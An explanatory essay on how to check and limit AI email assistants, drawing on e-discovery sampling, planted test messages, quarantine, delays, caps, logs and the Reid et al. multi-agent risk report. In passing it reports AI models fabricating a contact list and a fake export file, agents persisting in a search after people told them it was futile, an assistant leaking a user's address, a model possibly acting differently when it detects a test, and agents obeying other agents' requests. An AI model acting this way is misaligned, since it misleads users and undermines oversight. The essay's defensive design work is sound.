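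Lawyers often ask for a sample with a margin of error of two percentage points. Judge Johnston ordered one that required about 2,400 documents, according to e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)*. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn that people misread this margin. It is two percentage points of the whole pile, or 680 messages a year in the user's case, so such a sample can't distinguish 36 misses from 365. Grossman and Cormack compare this to asking 2,400 Canadians whether they received a cancer diagnosis that day. Probably nobody would say yes, and the survey would show only that fewer than 57,000 Canadians had.

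A vendor could get a much better estimate by sharing the work among its users. If 100,000 of them each judged one of their own discarded messages, and misses were as common as in the example, they would find about 107. The vendor could then put the rate between 0.09% and 0.13%. Each user would spend ten seconds, and no employee would need to read anyone's mail. The rate could still be much higher than average for some people, such as those who get a lot of important mail from strangers.

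### Mistakes outside the discard pile

A useless search can also have a low elusion rate. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a review that finds none of the relevant documents in a collection where 1% are relevant, yet has an elusion rate of only 1%. The rate is informative only alongside the size of the discard pile and the number of relevant documents the search found.

A second weakness came up in a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. According to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, Redgrave ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents, one with a generative AI tool and the other with older software and 24 human reviewers. The older software sampled its own discards, found nothing relevant, and reported that this review had found 100% of the relevant documents. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, and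 by that measure the review had found 64% of them.

Both figures were accurate. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* quotes Redgrave's explanation that human reviewers had marked relevant documents as irrelevant. Those documents were not in the software's discard pile, so sampling the pile could not reveal the mistakes. The article's author works for a company that sells document-review services and advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests. But he cites a 2024 comparison in which the estimate fell from 94% to 65% when researchers sampled everything, and two American courts have required the wider sample.

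Checking only the discarded messages in an inbox has the same weakness. If the assistant summarises the plumber's offer but leaves out the six o'clock deadline, or answers it badly, checking the discarded messages won't reveal the mistake. A proper check would therefore include messages that the assistant summarised or answered.

A good check would also hide what the assistant did with each message. Someone who knows she is reading only rejected items expects to find nothing, so Grossman and Cormack shuffle documents from all the categories together before an expert judges them. An assistant could similarly show its user 20 old messages, some discarded and some not, in random order and ask which ones she would have wanted to see.

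### Looking where mistakes are likely

Random sampling measures the miss rate but finds misses slowly. Suppose ten of the 93 daily discards fell just below the cut-off, and these contained four-fifths of the misses. A random sample of 300 discards would have a 28% chance of including at least one miss. Reading 300 of the borderline messages instead, a month's worth, would raise the chance to 91%.

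This check won't reveal confident mistakes, such as the one about the school nurse. The miss rate among borderline messages would also be about seven times too high as an estimate for the whole pile. The user would need a small random sample as well.

Another check is to list the first-time senders whose messages the assistant discarded. With eight such senders a day, the user could read the names and subject lines in about two minutes a week. The list would include the plumber but not the nurse, whose first message the user saw and dismissed. It will also get longer as machines send more mail. Kafasis (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox*, complains of dozens of nonsense emails a day, including a stranger's request for a wedding gift, payable in cryptocurrency.

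The most efficient check may be to plant test messages. A user could ask a friend to write from an unfamiliar address about something that matters, then see whether the assistant passes it on. Every planted message tests whether the assistant recognises an important message, while only one message in 930 in the discard pile is a miss. A user would need 149 planted messages with no miss to show with 95% confidence that the assistant misses fewer than 2% of important messages, compared with about 2,800 messages from the discard pile.

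Few users would write 149 tests, but a vendor could run thousands on a copy of the assistant after each update, using old messages with the names changed. The copy must not be able to send replies to real people, and the tests should not change what the user's own assistant has learned about her.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing human reviewers in a similar way, by mixing invented errors or repeats of past near misses into the actions they are asked to approve. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the report for the Australian government.

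Planted messages test only for problems that somebody thought of. An assistant could show the user every planted appointment message and still archive a recall notice because it looks like advertising. It might also behave differently if it recognised a test. Reid and colleagues suggest detecting secret price-fixing between agents by telling an agent in some runs that it is being evaluated and in others that nobody is watching, then comparing its behaviour. A vendor could do the same with planted mail.

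### Quarantine and delay

These checks find patterns of mistakes, usually too late to rescue the message that revealed them. Other measures make each mistake less harmful.

*Quarantine* means moving unwanted messages to a folder instead of deleting them. The Florida law firm whose server deleted suspected spam could have searched such a folder for the missing court order. But someone has to check the folder. Kafasis used to check his spam quarantines once a week and thought a clean inbox was worth the effort.

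A weekly check is more likely to find a message in time if its deadline is long. If a message arrives at a random time and needs an answer within three days, the user has a 43% chance of finding it in time. If the plumber needs an answer within six hours, the chance is under 4%. The user would always find a notice with a month's deadline in time, if she recognised it among the junk. Kafasis says AI-written mail is overwhelming his filters. If people respond by making their filters stricter, their quarantines will fill up and real messages will be harder to spot.

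An assistant can wait before it sends a reply. A pause would have let Matt Robb stop "Yep I'm here!" from going to a buyer while he was out, but only if he had looked at his phone. If someone checks her phone at random times, every two hours on average, a ten-minute delay gives her an 8% chance of seeing the draft before it goes. An hour's delay gives her a 39% chance, but it could also make her miss the plumber's deadline. Long delays suit replies that could do serious harm and aren't urgent.

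Reid and colleagues also propose a *clearance period*, during which either side can still withdraw from a deal their assistants have made. Suppose neither the user nor the plumber is bound until nine the next morning. She has time to read the terms, and he knows not to turn down other work yet. Her assistant can delay sending a message by itself, but a clearance period also needs the plumber's agreement, and he may refuse if he has another customer waiting.

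### Expiry dates and caps

An expiry date keeps an old permission from covering a situation the user never considered. It can also end forgotten tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, an assistant set up a job to check for another assistant's messages indefinitely, and a one-day limit would have ended the job after a day. Reid and colleagues suggest such limits for helper agents that could otherwise keep running after the agent that started them has shut down.

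Expiry does not prevent harm that happens before the permission expires, as it did in Robb's case. It also creates more requests. Twenty permissions that each last 90 days need about 81 renewals a year, and a user who renews them without thinking gets no protection.

Expiry dates are more promising for archiving rules. If a rule to archive mail from shops expires after three months, the user starts seeing advertisements again. That is annoying, but she notices it and can decide whether she still wants the rule.

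Caps limit how much an assistant can do before somebody intervenes. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how often an agent acts, its total usage, and how often it calls other software. The developer Mumega reported a loop that used 1.19 billion tokens in six hours. At that rate, a cap of ten million tokens would have stopped it after about three minutes.

A cap has to cover the total as well as each action. An assistant that may spend $300 at a time could make ten purchases and spend $3,000. Even a good cap doesn't stop a single harmful message, such as the one that disclosed Robb's address. A low cap can also cut off useful work, for example when a buyer sends one more question than the limit allows.

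To detect a loop, the assistant can count its replies in a thread and stop after, say, ten without a message from a person, much as the email standard RFC 3834 limits repeated notices. It could also stop earlier if the last few messages added nothing new. Neither check would catch two assistants that began treating a guess as fact within three messages, or end a deadlock, since nobody is sending anything.

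### Logs that include what the user did not see

A log of only sent replies and bookings leaves out wrongly discarded messages, which are the hardest mistakes to find. A more useful log would also list each discarded message with its sender, subject and the rule or estimate that led the assistant to discard it. When the user finally hears from the plumber, she could check whether the assistant discarded the earlier message because of her instruction about sales pitches or because of a default that put work first.

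Reid and colleagues suggest recording what an agent inferred from a message as well as what it received. For example, the log might show that the assistant read "Thursday instead of Friday" as a special offer. But an explanation that a language model writes afterwards may be as unreliable as Muse's confession to Robb. Ordinary software should record the facts, such as the estimated probability and the cut-off at that moment.

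A log can also help assistants avoid trusting information that other assistants made up. Reid and colleagues describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025 OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was an export of the list. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them spent four days searching for the list, although people kept telling them it didn't exist. A label showing that Sonnet had made the file itself, with no source, would have given them a reason to doubt it.

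Logs make it faster to find the cause of a problem, but they don't alert anyone to it. If a log lists 93 discards a day, someone still has to check all of them unless software picks out the doubtful ones. The log is also another copy of the user's private mail that somebody has to protect.

### Geoff Cox's household rules

Geoff Cox, the Seattle parent whose assistant writes a daily school digest, uses several of these measures. According to Cross, the assistant can read his Gmail but can't change it. It sends email from its own account, and only to a list that Cox shares with his wife. It isn't allowed to reply to the schools or change the calendar, so it gives the parents a link to add each event themselves.

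The schools' messaging app, TalkingPoints, texts a code whenever someone signs in. Cox considered giving the assistant a phone number so that it could read the codes, but decided against it because whoever controlled that number would have a key to the account. When a session expires, the assistant stops and waits for him to type the code.

Each failure Cox noticed led to a new rule or check. After the assistant left TalkingPoints out of a weekly email, he required it to check the app on every run and put a warning at the top of the digest if it can't. Before reporting that it has lost access, it must try to open a page that only a signed-in user can reach. It now calculates weekdays from dates, and a small program checks every email for formatting errors before it goes out.

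Cox keeps the instructions in files that record every change, and 185 automated tests run whenever he changes them. He has also published a template for similar assistants. In that design, the AI finds and judges items, but ordinary code scores them and writes the output. The assistant drops any item without a source, and a failed run still produces a record with a section on what went wrong.

These measures are sensible, and most take an engineer little effort, though few parents would write 185 tests. They protect better against wrong actions than against omissions. An assistant without permission to reply to a school can't do so, however badly it misreads a message. But the warning that appears when the assistant can't reach TalkingPoints won't appear if it reads a teacher's message there and wrongly decides to leave it out. The rule about sources prevents invented events, but it could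 also remove a real one if the assistant loses track of where it read about it.

Cross reports no comparison of the digests with the original mail. Cox could make one by reading all the school emails and counting what the digests had missed. The family received only about 200 in six weeks, so at 30 seconds each this would take about an hour and 40 minutes.

### Requests from somebody else's assistant

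Cox's assistant never writes to the schools, so it avoids a problem that Reid and colleagues discuss at length. A *confused deputy* is a program that has permission to do something and does it for another program that lacks that permission. Suppose the plumber's assistant can't open the user's files, so it asks her assistant for a copy of her tenancy agreement to check whether the landlord should pay for the repair. If her assistant sends the agreement, the plumber's assistant has got around the restriction, even if nobody had bad intentions.

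Reid and colleagues say language models are especially prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction. They propose two remedies. The first is to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs. For example, an assistant arranging a repair might get the calendar and the address but not the folder of contracts. The second is to check before every sensitive action that the user has authorised it, and never to accept another agent's request as proof.

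Narrow permissions don't help when the assistant needs the sensitive information for its task, as in Robb's case. The second remedy also requires a clear record of what the user has authorised.

An invented example in the report shows why one check at the start isn't enough. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on computer hardware. While the agent is negotiating, its manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and changes it. The agent doesn't check the limit again, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Because the seller is another business, the company can't simply cancel and has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

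Some of the models in Liu's tests made the same mistake. Ordinary software can prevent it with almost no extra work by looking up the current limit just before the assistant accepts. This only works if the user changed the setting and didn't just mention the new limit in a chat.

Other measures require both sides to cooperate. Two assistants may use the same word differently. For example, the plumber's assistant may write "confirmed" for a slot that he can still move. Reid and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary, and suggest that both assistants state the terms in a fixed format before they commit to a deal. Each side could also sign its own log cryptographically, so that the other can tell if anyone alters it later. The signature would show that the signer vouched for the entries, but not that they were true.

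Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the first, one organisation controls all the agents and can apply every measure itself. In the second, several organisations accept common rules. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no shared authority, and each should treat the others as untrustworthy. They leave dealings between personal assistants to future work, but two assistants from different companies emailing each other seem closest to the third setting.

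Agents would need a way to prove whom they act for. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues identities to agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a free service that gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections, as an example of the kind of service agents lack. A platform such as Facebook Marketplace could require a shared vocabulary and a clearance period without waiting for a general standard, because both sides already have accounts there.

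### Which measures have evidence behind them

Reid and colleagues say their measures could work in principle, but do not test them. Other sources provide evidence for some of the measures, though often from a different kind of work.

| Measure | Who could apply it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling discards | The user, or a vendor across many users | Tested on legal documents, where it sometimes made a review look much better than it was |
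| Planted tests | The user for a few, the vendor for many | Anthropic tested people who approve commands, but not assistants that sort mail |
| Quarantine | User or vendor | Long use in spam filters |
| Delayed sending | Vendor | Proposed |
| Expiry dates | The user, if the vendor offers them | Muse has time limits, but their effect on errors is unknown |
| Limits enforced by software | Vendor, with amounts the user sets | In Liu's tests, a software guard stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements |
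| Limits on repeated replies | Either side alone | An email standard since 2004, written for simpler programs |
| Logs of discarded messages | Vendor | Proposed |
| Clearance periods, shared vocabulary and signed logs | Both sides, through a shared standard or platform | Proposed |

The best-supported measure for assistants themselves is therefore a limit that the model can't override, at least for preventing unauthorised deals. The evidence is weakest for missed messages. Reid and colleagues note that public records of agent failures mostly contain dramatic cases, such as Summer Yue's deleted mail, and that nobody collects the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

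Courts have found a simple way to reveal such failures. In a dispute between the companies O2COOL and Deal Genius, a January 2023 order quoted by FindLaw required Deal Genius to disclose how many documents its search had set aside, how many of those it had sampled, and how many relevant ones it had found. An assistant's vendor could publish the same three numbers for discarded messages after every update.
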